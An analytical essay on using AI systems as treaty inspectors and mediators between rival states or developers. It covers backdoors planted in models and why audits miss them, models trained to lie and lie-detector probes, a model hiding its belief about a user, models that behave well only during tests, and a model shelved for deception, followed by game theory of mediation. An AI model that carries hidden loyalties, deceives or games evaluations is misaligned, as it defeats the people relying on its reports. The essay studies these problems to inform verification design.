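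Even this ledger would not make the rules themselves safe. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that attestation shows which program ran but not whether it enforced the right disclosure policy. Tests can prove that a system leaks but not that it is secure, because a better attack may exist than the ones tried. The timing of a laboratory's computing jobs may also reveal its research strategy, even when all the data stays sealed. A navy would face the same problem if its audits became longer or more frequent in the weeks before an operation because the auditor had more decisions to read. It could hide the change by holding audits at fixed times and making them all the same length, however much there was to read.

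## How rivals could come to trust the same AI system

Even if an AI inspector never leaks a secret, the side that receives its answers needs to be able to trust them. Suppose navy A built the inspector that tells navy B whether A's officers review every target. The inspector could answer thousands of test questions correctly, yet always report that A is complying when a particular signal appears in A's records. Engineers call this kind of hidden trigger a backdoor.

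In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman described models that behave normally until they receive a signal that would never arise by chance, then turn against their users. He imagined a contractor using a code word to make the US military's AI systems work for the contractor. More testing does little to rule this out. If B thinks a backdoor is 5 per cent likely and none of its tests contains the signal, a clean model and a backdoored one will do equally well, so B should still put the chance of a backdoor at 5 per cent after a million correct answers.

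Governments already have this problem with large software products. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that if Windows contained CIA backdoors, Russian or Chinese experts could not find all of them by examining the program. Their governments could stop buying Windows if the experts found one, but finding none would prove little. An AI system also runs inside ordinary software, which can have backdoors of its own.

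B has four separate things to find out about A's inspector:

- **Is this the agreed model?** A might show B one model and run another. Attestation addresses this, as far as B trusts the chip that signs it.
- **Did A train it as claimed?** A might have added data that it never declared.
- **Is it honest in general?** A model can learn to deceive even if nobody wanted it to.
- **Is it honest when A's interests are at stake?** Shulman's example is an official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and hears that the best rule is one that suits OpenAI.

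A good answer to one of these questions gives little evidence about the others. Rival A could train the agreed model exactly as it claimed and still end up with a dishonest one. A model could also be honest about chemistry, shipping and rival B's fleet, and lie only about rival A's fleet.

### Training a model together or rebuilding it

The two governments could train the inspector jointly. Their engineers would choose the data, write the training program and watch the run together. Shulman similarly recommends that people whom each faction trusts help create, train or audit a model. Neither side could then easily add something without the other noticing, and the model would have no single maker to favour.

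But nobody can read all the text that goes into a large model, so the side with better engineers might still add something without the other noticing. The side that is ahead would also be teaching its rival how to build advanced AI, so it would probably hold back its best methods, which would leave the joint model weaker than its own. A weaker model may be good enough to read decision logs, but it is less likely to be able to forecast an arms race. Even if both governments act in good faith, they could still produce a model that deceives them both.

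If A has already trained a model, B could try to rebuild it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, suggested that both parties inspect all the training data, retrain the model from scratch and check that they get the same weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Programmers do something similar when they compile published source code and check that the result matches the program they downloaded.

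Rebuilding takes about as much computing power as the original training. The run also has to be exactly repeatable, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can round them differently, and B couldn't tell a rounding difference from tampering. The greatest obstacle is that A has to hand over the data and methods. If zero-knowledge proofs of training become practical for the largest models, they might let A prove that it followed the declared procedure without handing over either.

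A perfect match would show that the model came from that data and procedure. But if the data contained a backdoor, the rebuilt model would too. Shulman thought Wiblin's proposal too optimistic for a similar reason. People have deliberately put vulnerabilities into open-source software, where anyone can read the code, and even a record of every change and every team meeting might not expose them. He still wanted the records, because a saboteur who has to falsify more of them has more chances to make a mistake.

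Access to a model's training data seems to help auditors a lot. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who could only question a model almost never discovered a planted loyalty unless they knew whom it served, and even then they usually missed it. Checks of the training data did better.

### What the theory of undetectable backdoors implies

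A mathematical result gives B a further reason for doubt. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier, a program that decides which loan applications to approve. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. Could the bank discover this backdoor?

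They proved that if the bank can only feed applications to the classifier and see the answers, the company can hide such a backdoor in any classifier so well that the bank cannot find even one application on which the backdoored and honest versions differ. They also proved that, for certain simple training methods, the bank cannot tell whether there is a backdoor even if it has the complete classifier and all its training data. In this second case, the company uses the right data and follows the right procedure, and cheats only in how it picks the random numbers that training requires. "Cannot" here means that no efficient computation would succeed, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

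So B should not treat a thorough search that finds nothing as proof that A's inspector has no backdoor. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove that every backdoor is undetectable, and a real saboteur may hide one much less well than the theory allows. Their proof for an examiner with full access covers two simple kinds of model, which developers train very differently from large language models. They left open whether it extends to other popular methods.

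Prevention may also be possible. If A could cheat only through the random numbers used in training, B could help choose them. A would pick a number and commit to it by sending B only its fingerprint. B would then send a number of its own, A would reveal its number, and the two would be combined. As long as one side chose at random, neither could control the combined number. B would still need proof that A used it in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this kind of procedure, but warn that it suits a customer who is buying only computing power. A rival that is behind in AI would also depend on the trainer's expertise, which makes it much harder to protect.

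Cleaning a model without first finding the backdoor is less promising. B could train A's model a little more to try to disrupt any backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that some of their backdoors survive this. Adding random noise to the model's inputs can work if B knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. But if A knows what noise B will add, A can design the trigger to withstand it.

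A more recent paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), gives reason to worry less about backdoors that a developer plants only through the labels on training examples. The training run that teaches the model the rule for recognising the trigger is itself a method for learning that rule, so an examiner with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the developer used could run the same method and reconstruct it. If the rule is too hard for the examiner to learn this way, it was too hard for the model as well. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction.

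This would help B after it had caught the inspector misbehaving many times. At the start, B has no examples of the trigger and doesn't know whether one exists. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a backdoor from detecting it. The proof does not cover developers who tamper with the random numbers or edit the weights directly.

A backdoor also works only if its owner can get the signal to the model. In the bank's case, a customer does this by submitting the altered application. In the naval case, A writes the records that the inspector reads, so it could easily put the signal in them. It therefore seems unwise to let A both train the inspector and supply its evidence. If B trained the inspector instead, A would have no key to use, but A might fear that B's model would make false accusations.

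### Separate models and a majority vote

If neither side trusts the other's model, each could bring its own. For example, A, B and a neutral country could each train a model, and the three models would read A's records in a sealed facility and vote on whether A has complied. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that majority voting is one way to make a backdoor harmless without finding it.

Suppose each of the three models has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, and that these chances are independent. The chance that exactly two are compromised is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, and the chance that all three are is 0.05³. These add up to about 0.7 per cent, so a majority of the models is about seven times less likely to be compromised than a single model.

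However, the models may share a flaw. All three developers might have trained on the same poisoned web pages, started from the same free model or used the same faulty software. In the next table, each model's total risk is still 5 per cent, but part of it comes from a single flaw that would compromise all three at once.

| Part of each model's risk that comes from a shared flaw | Chance of a compromised majority |
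|---|---|
| None | 0.7 per cent |
| One fifth | 1.5 per cent |
| One half | 2.7 per cent |
| All | 5 per cent |

Even if only a fifth of the risk is shared, the shared flaw accounts for about two thirds of the danger that remains after the vote. Rivals who wanted to rely on a vote would therefore do better to make their models more different than to add a fourth and fifth that resemble the first three.

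The calculation also treats the three models alike, but B would not. B might assume that A's model will always clear A. A would then need only one of the other two to be compromised in its favour, and the chance of that is nearly 10 per cent. B would be safer relying on its own model alone, which has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised.

B could instead insist that a clean report require all three votes. Even if A's model always clears A, the chance of a false clean report would fall to 0.25 per cent, because both other models would have to be compromised. But A would object that B's model could block every clean report. The rivals could treat a split vote like any other alarm and have people check it before accusing A.

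All of this assumes that B can build a good enough model. If A is far ahead, A's model may detect things in the records that B's model misses.

### Letting a weaker model question a stronger one

B might still be able to use A's stronger model without trusting it. Checking an argument is often easier than coming up with it, so a weaker model may be able to follow a demonstration it could not have produced. Shulman suggested to 80,000 Hours that a country with weaker AI could have its own model cross-examine the stronger one, under rules that make lies hard to sustain.

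Suppose the log shows that an officer approved a strike after two seconds, and A's model attributes this to a fault in the ship's clock. B's model might never have produced this explanation itself, but it can check the explanation against other records. If the clock was faulty, other entries from it should show the same error, and the ship's radio log should differ from the clock's times by the same amount. There may also be a repair record from before the inspection. If A's model invented the fault, all of these records would have to fit the story, including some that A had already committed to and could no longer change.

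Shulman compared the rules for such questioning to those that keep scientists honest, such as filming an experiment or announcing a hypothesis before collecting the data. He also mentioned an early test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its researchers had GPT-4 write programs with deliberate backdoors, then tried procedures for getting good code from it without letting a backdoor through. The procedures helped but did not catch every backdoor.

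The two navies could measure how well their own rules worked by rewarding the stronger model for lying about cases where both sides know the answer, then counting how many lies the weaker model missed. The arithmetic is the same as for random checks of a log, so if the weaker model caught all 299 lies in a test, that would suggest that fewer than 1 per cent of similar lies would succeed. The lies in a real inspection may not be similar, however, because a model with a hidden loyalty might save its best lies for one.

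Cross-examination is also better at exposing false claims than omissions. If A's model leaves out a secret set of firing decisions, B's model has to think to ask about them, and the stronger model may be better at steering the conversation elsewhere. Forecasts are even harder to check, because the claim that an arms race will probably end in war may rest on hundreds of judgements, and the weaker model can't confirm most of them by looking something up.

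### Reading a model's internal states

A more direct approach is to look inside the model while it answers. A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Researchers can fit a simple statistical test, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model is lying.

Testing whether a probe works requires a model that says one thing and believes another. Such a model is hard to produce, because one that has learned to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat the phrase without any belief. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

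Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore trained 13 models of their own and checked what each one believed by reading its chain of thought, the notes a model writes for itself before it answers. One model assumed that its user was a woman. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, the model chose feminine word endings. When the user asked directly whether it thought they were male or female, the model wrote in its notes that it knew the user was female and should deny it, then replied that it had no information.

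They tested four lie detectors and scored each by averaging the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. When models lied because they were instructed to, all four detectors did better with more capable models. On lies that models had been trained to tell, which are closer to what a rival fears, two existing detectors scored 0.50 and 0.52. A new probe, which looks at the model's activations when someone asks whether it has just lied, scored 0.65. A second AI model that read the chain of thought did best, scoring 0.82.

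Suppose B thinks an answer is equally likely to be honest or a lie, and tests it with a detector that is as likely to miss a lie as to flag an honest answer. If the detector scores 0.65, a clean result should make B 65 per cent sure that the answer is honest. If it scores 0.82, B should be 82 per cent sure. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support claims about a model's beliefs with something like 95 per cent confidence. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach of current methods. A treaty that depended on one model's answers would need detectors good enough to fulfil the strong hope.

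The score of 0.82 probably overstates how well the detector works, because the test included only models whose hidden beliefs showed up in their notes, which is where the detector looks. Newer models may also write down less of what they are thinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

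Probes may also detect the wrong thing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models play characters such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who believes the Sun circles the Earth. The models gave false answers in character, though they answered correctly when not playing a part. Many of the eight probes from earlier research failed to flag these false answers.

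To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then offered the correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. A probe that rates the wrong answer as more truthful is responding to obedience. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of three tests like this. A probe that responds to obedience might clear a treaty inspector that lies on its maker's orders, because the inspector is being obedient. The researchers' new probe passed all three tests, but they still call current lie detectors "far from reliable".

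Some newer tools translate a model's activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to examine, one to describe the activations in words and the other to reconstruct the activations from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain much of the original information.

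Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. Rivals would want to know this about an AI inspector, because one that recognises tests could behave well only during them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had automated investigators try to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those given the method did better than those without it.

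Rivals would have reservations, though. The training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate, but those descriptions may not be true. The translator also starts as a copy of the suspect, so B might wonder whether it shares the suspect's loyalties. And B needs access to the model's activations, which A may refuse to give.

Even developers rely only partly on these tools. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has moved away from trying to understand them completely and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Smith and co-authors described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that turn internal activity into text, but as of December 2026 the team does not consider them reliable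 enough to be a primary defence. Anthropic has full access to its own models and knows how it trained them, advantages a foreign government would lack.

### A system can be honest without its rival having reason to believe it

Ordinary tests can reveal dishonesty that nobody planted. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, explained that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its permissions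 and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

An AI inspector would need both of those qualities. The episode suggests that developers can measure them well enough to notice a decline, and that a newer model may be less honest than an older one. Rivals would therefore have to test every update to an agreed inspector. But OpenAI was looking for a flaw in its own model and had no wish to hide it. A foreign government learned of the problem from OpenAI and the press. If OpenAI had announced that the model passed, that government would have had little evidence beyond OpenAI's word.

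B can best judge whether A's model is honest when A's interests are at stake by looking at answers that hurt A. Shulman made a similar point about American politics to 80,000 Hours. He hoped that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, would tell conservatives true things they didn't expect to hear, because they would be less likely to suspect that their opponents had built it to deceive them. In the same way, B can readily believe A's inspector when it reports that A broke the rules, but B most needs to be able to trust a report that A kept them. A could also let its inspector admit to small violations so that B would believe it when it denied a large one.

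Suppose that A's inspector is honest and A has kept every promise. A's engineers may have excellent reasons to trust the inspector, since they know they didn't plant anything in it. But they can't convince B just by saying so, any more than A could prove its strength that way. B needs evidence that a dishonest system would have been unlikely to produce. B's leaders can't judge the model's weights themselves, so they need to hear about that evidence from their own experts.

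If B doesn't get that evidence, the inspector's honesty makes no difference to what B does. Suppose that B gains 0.1 by leaving its officers in place if A is complying, but loses 0.6 if A has secretly switched to automatic fire. B should leave them there only if it is at least 86 per cent sure that A is complying. If a clean report from an inspector B doubts leaves it only 80 per cent sure, B will switch to automatic fire, even though the report is true.

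The rivals could close that gap by getting better evidence about the inspector or by limiting what B would lose if it believed a false report. If B had enough warning or protection to reduce its loss in a betrayal from 0.6 to 0.2, it would need to be only 67 per cent sure, and it could rely on the same inspector without better evidence.

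## AI systems as mediators and the problem of neutrality

Rivals must agree on terms before an inspector can check compliance, and they may never agree if each is afraid to say what it would accept. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, would both like to pause the training of larger models. A would accept a pause of up to six months and B would accept up to four. If A reveals its limit, B learns that A is keen on a pause and can demand something in return for agreeing to one. B is afraid to reveal its own limit for the same reason. So each announces that it will stop when the other does, and both continue training larger models.

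A mediator who heard both limits in private could propose four months without telling either developer what the other had said.

### A negotiation inside a sealed computer

An AI system could do this inside a secure enclave. The two developers would first approve the system, as rivals would approve an AI inspector, and each would then send it a confidential statement. Developer A might say that it needs an exemption for safety research, and developer B might say that A must not use the pause to install more chips. The system would look for terms that satisfy both, perhaps after asking each side further questions. It would then send both the same proposal, or the words "no deal", and the operator would erase everything else.

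Two parties can already use cryptography to compare secret numbers without a mediator. A language model is useful because the rivals' conditions are in ordinary language. It might identify that one rival's exemption covers experiments the other sees as a way to build stronger models, and suggest a narrower definition.

Failed mediation would reveal much less than failed direct talks, but it would still reveal something. If B was willing to accept a pause of any length, it could infer from "no deal" that A would accept none. The more flexible side therefore learns more. A developer could also probe its rival by submitting a six-month minimum, then five, then four, until there was a deal, so the rivals would have to limit the number of attempts.

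### Why a mediator who wants peace is hard to believe

Mediators also pass on warnings, and Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, explains why the parties often ignore them. In the earlier example of the two navies, only A knows their relative strength. Without more information, B makes the low offer of 0.3, and the two sides race half the time. Suppose a mediator studies A's fleet and concludes that there is only a 20 per cent chance that A is strong. If the mediator says so, B will make the low offer and there will be a 20 per cent chance of a race. If the mediator instead claims that A is probably strong, B will offer 0.6 and there will be no race.

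A mediator who cares only about preventing a race will therefore always say that A is strong. B knows this, so it learns nothing from the warning. Kydd concludes that B will believe the warning only from a mediator who is partly on B's side, because that mediator would not want B to give up 0.6 unnecessarily.

Kydd illustrates this with two warnings. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, while Russian officials were warning Milosevic to take a NATO ground attack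 seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd thinks he believed the Russians because they were on Serbia's side, but notes that another scholar doubts that Russia was still on Serbia's side and that the threat of invasion mattered.

*When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006) finds a similar problem when a mediator tries to persuade two parties to trust each other. In a single round of talks, a mediator interested only in cooperation is ineffective. The result assumes that mediators have no intrinsic commitment to honesty.

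An AI mediator that both sides knew to be honest would not fit that assumption. It would tell B when A was probably weak, even though this made a race more likely, so B could believe it when it said A was probably strong. Suppose its assessment of A is right 80 per cent of the time. B would then make the high offer when told that A was probably strong and the low offer otherwise, and the chance of a race would fall from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. The mediator could achieve this without favouring B.

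This requires a mediator with its own source of information. If the mediator relied on what A told it, A would claim to be strong, just as it would to B directly. An AI system could check some of A's claims against A's records, but a record of how many ships a government has does not show how much that government would sacrifice to avoid a war.

### How a mediator can help by withholding what it knows

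*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models how a mediator can prevent some conflicts even with no information of its own, no money and no power to impose terms. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) turns the model into a game with simple numbers.

Two sides have to divide a prize worth 1. Each is equally likely to be weak or strong, and only it knows which. Fighting shrinks the prize to 0.7. A strong side that fights a weak one takes all of it, while two equal sides get 0.35 each. An equal split satisfies a weak side but not a strong one, which can expect 0.525 from fighting. The mediator asks each side in private whether it is strong, then follows rules that both sides know:

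| What the two sides report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.7 for the strong side and 0.3 for the weak side five times in eight, and otherwise an equal split |
| Both strong | Proposes an equal split half the time, and otherwise gives up, which leads to a fight |

If both sides answer honestly, a strong side that receives a proposal for an equal split can't tell whether its rival is weak. Under the rules, the chance that the rival is weak is 3/7. Fighting is therefore worth 3/7 × 0.7 + 4/7 × 0.35 = 0.5, the same as the equal split, so the strong side has no reason to refuse. If it knew that its rival was weak, it would fight, because fighting would be worth 0.7.

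A weak side also has no reason to lie. If it admits its weakness, it gets 0.5 from a weak rival and 0.375 on average from a strong one, or 0.4375 overall. If it claims to be strong, it gets 0.625 on average from a weak rival. But when its rival is strong, the mediator gives up half the time, and the weak side then loses everything, so its overall average is still 0.4375.

The two sides fight only if both are strong and the mediator gives up, which happens one time in eight. If they had to announce their strength to each other directly, a strong side would always know when its rival was weak and insist on 0.7. That would make bluffing more attractive, so talks would have to break down more often to deter it. Under the model's formulas, the two sides would then fight one time in five. Hörner and colleagues prove that an arbitrator who could impose a settlement would not prevent more fights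 than this powerless mediator does.

A useful mediator therefore has to be honest without telling everything it knows. In this example, it makes no false statements and doesn't mislead the strong side, which knows the rules and can work out the three-in-seven chance itself. But if the strong side asks whether its rival is weak, the mediator must refuse to answer, even when the rival is strong, because refusing only when the rival is weak would reveal the weakness. An AI system trained to share everything relevant with whoever asks would ruin the negotiation.

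For the same reason, the strong side can't replace the mediator with its own trusted AI adviser. Once it had read the rival's confession, an adviser loyal to the strong side would recommend refusing the equal split. The rival would expect this and so would not confess.

The mediator also has to abandon some talks in which both sides would rather share the prize than fight. In 2003, Kydd objected that the mediator in models of this kind is an "automaton", and that a real mediator who wanted peace would not walk away from a possible deal. An AI system that follows a fixed program approved by both sides is much closer to an automaton than a diplomat is, so the theory might fit it better than it fits the people economists developed it for.

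However, the rivals might restart the talks themselves. In this example the mediator quits only if both sides claim to be strong, so each learns from the breakdown that its rival claimed this too. Two sides that really are strong would now both prefer an equal split to fighting. If a weak side expects the talks to resume and end in an equal split, it has less to fear from bluffing. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that mediation may do no better than direct talks if the mediator's commitment to quit is hard to enforce. It is also hard to imagine a government approving software that would sometimes allow an avoidable war, even if the same rule prevented more wars overall.

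### Why some worthwhile deals will still fail

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved a limit on what any mediator can do when the parties have secrets. Suppose a seller owns a painting and a buyer wants it. Each knows what the painting is worth to them, but to everyone else, each value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Ideally, they would trade whenever the buyer values the painting more.

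They might each name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. If the seller values the painting at $40 and the buyer at $60, honest prices would produce a sale at $50. But the seller gains by asking for more and the buyer by offering less. When each responds as well as possible to the other, the seller asks for about $52 and the buyer offers about $48, so there is no sale and they miss out on a combined gain of $20.

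No set of rules avoids this problem completely. The rules have to make sellers better off for admitting to a low value and buyers better off for admitting to a high one. If every worthwhile sale is to go ahead, these rewards add up to more than the sales are worth. An outsider would have to pay a subsidy averaging about $17 per negotiation, which is as much as the traders gain on average when they make every worthwhile sale.

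Without a subsidy, the best possible rules produce a sale only when the buyer values the painting at least $25 more than the seller does. The simple procedure already achieves this. It misses about 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable, so the traders still get about 84 per cent of the possible gains.

An honest mediator does not make the parties honest. If A demands compensation for pausing and B has to decide how much to pay, both have reason to exaggerate, however trustworthy the mediator is. In its sketch of a neutral AI mediator, Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes gain by misreporting. It suggests aiming for a system in which lying rarely helps, doesn't help much, or helps only in circumstances that are hard to recognise.

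Rivals may be able to avoid the theorem's conditions. One is that nobody can be sure beforehand that a deal is worthwhile. If the seller's value were certainly below $40 and the buyer's certainly above $60, they could always trade at $50. Similarly, if both developers were sure that even the more confident of them would prefer a four-month pause to racing, they could agree on four months without revealing anything else.

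Whether developers have a reason to lie also depends on what the mediator asks them. Suppose two developers will pause for the same length of time, without paying each other. Each tells the mediator its ideal length, and the mediator announces the shorter of the two. The developer that wants the shorter pause gets exactly what it wants. The other can make the pause shorter by lying but never longer, so neither gains from a lie. Either would have reason to bluff again if one of them asked for a payment or a special exemption.

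### What experiments with AI mediators have found

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and well-known test of AI mediation. It used the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that looks for common ground on political questions. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system chose a winner by simulated election. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

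The study's 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the AI statements at just over 56 per cent. Members of a group also tended to agree more afterwards, but the participants were looking for wording they could all endorse, and nobody had to give anything up.

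In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), 344 participants negotiated with each other in pairs over the sale of a fictional web address. In half of the experiment, pairs that had reached a deal then spoke to an AI mediator. It interviewed each person privately and proposed a new deal, which replaced the old one only if both accepted.

Of 75 pairs, 65 accepted the new deal. People who had used the mediator rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who had not. Some of the difference may come from the extra attention, because the second group had no interview. The mediator left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals and added terms that the pairs had overlooked, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. So it found terms that benefited both sides, but the people had already settled the price, where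 one side's gain was the other's loss.

The price was deliberately settled first, because a buyer with an urgent deadline will hide it while the seller can still charge more. Once the price is settled, the buyer can safely reveal the deadline and ask for a quick transfer. Rivals could likewise sign a simple agreement first and let an AI mediator improve it later. But a navy that revealed a weakness after signing would still be in danger, because its rival could break the agreement and attack.

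Angry disputes are a harder test. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play a seller arguing over a basketball jersey with a customer played by an AI system. Each dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator, or no mediator.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47 per cent |
| None | 59 | 54 per cent |
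| Untrained person | 50 | 58 per cent |

These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.53). The AI mediator did calm people down, and it suggested trade-offs at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. The researchers also showed it what each side had said it cared about most, an advantage it would lack when mediating between rivals.

Casella and colleagues tested the theory of Hörner and colleagues with 144 participants and a computer that followed the rules in the table above. Weak players admitted their weakness 31 per cent of the time when writing to their opponent and 57 per cent when writing to the computer. Confidentiality made people more honest, as the theory predicts, but did not make peace more frequent.

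One reason is that the best rules leave no margin for error. If four in ten weak players claim to be strong, a strong player who is offered an equal split can expect about 0.51 from fighting and 0.50 from accepting, so refusing is slightly better. A designer could offer the 0.7 share more often, say three times in four, and give up on six in ten of the talks in which both sides claim strength. The equal split would then be worth accepting as long as no more than a third of weak players lied. But even if everyone were honest, the chance of a fight would rise from 12.5 to 15 per cent.

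The stakes in these experiments were far lower than those between states. The sellers arguing about the jersey could earn an extra $3, and the participants in Casella's experiment took home $28 on average. They had no intelligence agencies to study the mediator for weeks and no experts to search for messages that would fool it. No treaty depended on whether they kept their word. The results suggest that AI can find terms the parties overlooked and that people will confide in it, which may be enough to start using it in low-stakes talks between companies. They provide little evidence about whether a government would tell an AI system how much it fears a war.

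### What counts as an equal concession

A mediator may be completely honest and still favour one side in its choice of proposal. Suppose that developer A has 300,000 advanced chips and developer B has 100,000. They ask an AI mediator for an equal reduction that brings the total down to 300,000. At least three proposals fit that description:

| What is equal | A keeps | B keeps | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
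| The number of chips each gives up | 250,000 | 50,000 | 5 to 1 |
| The percentage each gives up | 225,000 | 75,000 | 3 to 1 |
| The maximum each may have | 200,000 | 100,000 | 2 to 1 |

The mediator could truthfully describe any of these as equal treatment. The date on which it counts chips matters too. If B expects another 100,000 chips next month, counting today's chips treats that order as something B has yet to earn, while counting next month's treats it as something B already has.

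Even if the rivals agree on the baseline, they still need a rule for comparing gains. Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 10, one proposal would satisfy A at 9 and B at 3, and another would satisfy both at 5. A utilitarian rule picks the first proposal because its total score is higher. A Rawlsian rule picks the second because its least satisfied party scores higher. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that researchers tried a range of rules, from utilitarian to Rawlsian, in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. They warn that rules based on the strength of people's preferences may reward those who exaggerate.

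The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, which reduces this problem in a group, but rankings are less useful for two rivals. If A and B rank the proposals in opposite orders, every vote is a tie, and whoever wrote the tie-breaking rule decides the outcome.

The chosen rule may also fail to determine how the system behaves. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine gave majority and minority opinions their proportionate weight in its first statements, but gave minority opinions too much weight after receiving people's criticisms, although its designers had not asked it to. Critics discussed in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* argue that the system's goal, its training data and its method of counting preferences each contain a view of what deliberation is for.

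A biased proposal can still be better than no proposal. Both rivals can refuse it, so a mediator that always favours rival A over rival B can only move the terms within the range that both prefer to no deal. B may accept a slightly unfair pause because it prefers that to racing. But if B expects the same bias in every later negotiation, and each deal leaves A a little stronger, B has good reason to reject the mediator at the start.

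### Favour towards a country, a language or a developer

An AI mediator might favour one country without anyone intending it. Hale and Gratch warn that language models may take an overly Western perspective and could make disputes between cultures worse. Their experiment and Yang and Nyarko's included only people in the United States, so the results can't show whether a mediator would treat an American and a Chinese negotiator alike.

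Rivals could test a system's neutrality themselves before relying on it. They would invent several hundred disputes, then write a second version of each with the countries' names swapped and everything else the same. A neutral mediator should propose the same terms for both versions, with the names swapped. Suppose the system fails to do so in 100 of the disputes, and 65 of these failures favour the same country. If it had no overall preference, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur less than once in 200 tests.

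They should repeat the test in each side's language. A model's training text usually differs between English and Chinese, so the model may describe the same dispute differently in each. Two delegations that use the same system in their own languages might then form different ideas of what is reasonable. Translation also matters if they negotiate through a single text. For example, if the word for "control" suggests supervision in one language and command in the other, a promise of human control would require different things in each.

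The mirror test has limits. Real countries differ in ways that may give a mediator good reason to propose different terms for them. A system that treats "Country X" and "Country Y" alike may still apply a rule that favors the country with more chips. A mediator, like an inspector, might also behave well only during tests.

When the rivals are AI companies, one of them may have built the mediator. Even if the mediator has no hidden loyalty to that company, it may have learned to use terms the way the company does. Suppose company A's published policies count tests of new models as safety research, and A trained the mediator on those policies. When company B asks for an exemption for safety research only, the mediator may honestly assume that the exemption covers A's tests. Swapping the companies' names would not expose this bias, because it is in the definition of safety research. The companies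 could have B's model draft terms for the same case and check where the two drafts differ.

Forethought says that a complete system of AI arbitration, in which the AI's decision would bind the parties, needs a level of fairness and neutrality that is not attainable today. A mediator needs less of both because its proposals are not binding, but each side still has to believe that it is not working against them.

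### How true statements can favour one side

Suppose that navy A has had three accidents with automated targeting in 30,000 hours of use, and navy B has had one in 5,000 hours. A reported its accidents at once, while B hid its accident for a month. A mediator could open the talks with either of these summaries:

- Navy A has had three accidents and navy B has had one, so A should accept stricter limits.
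- Navy B has had accidents at twice the rate of navy A and was slower to report them, so B should accept stricter limits.

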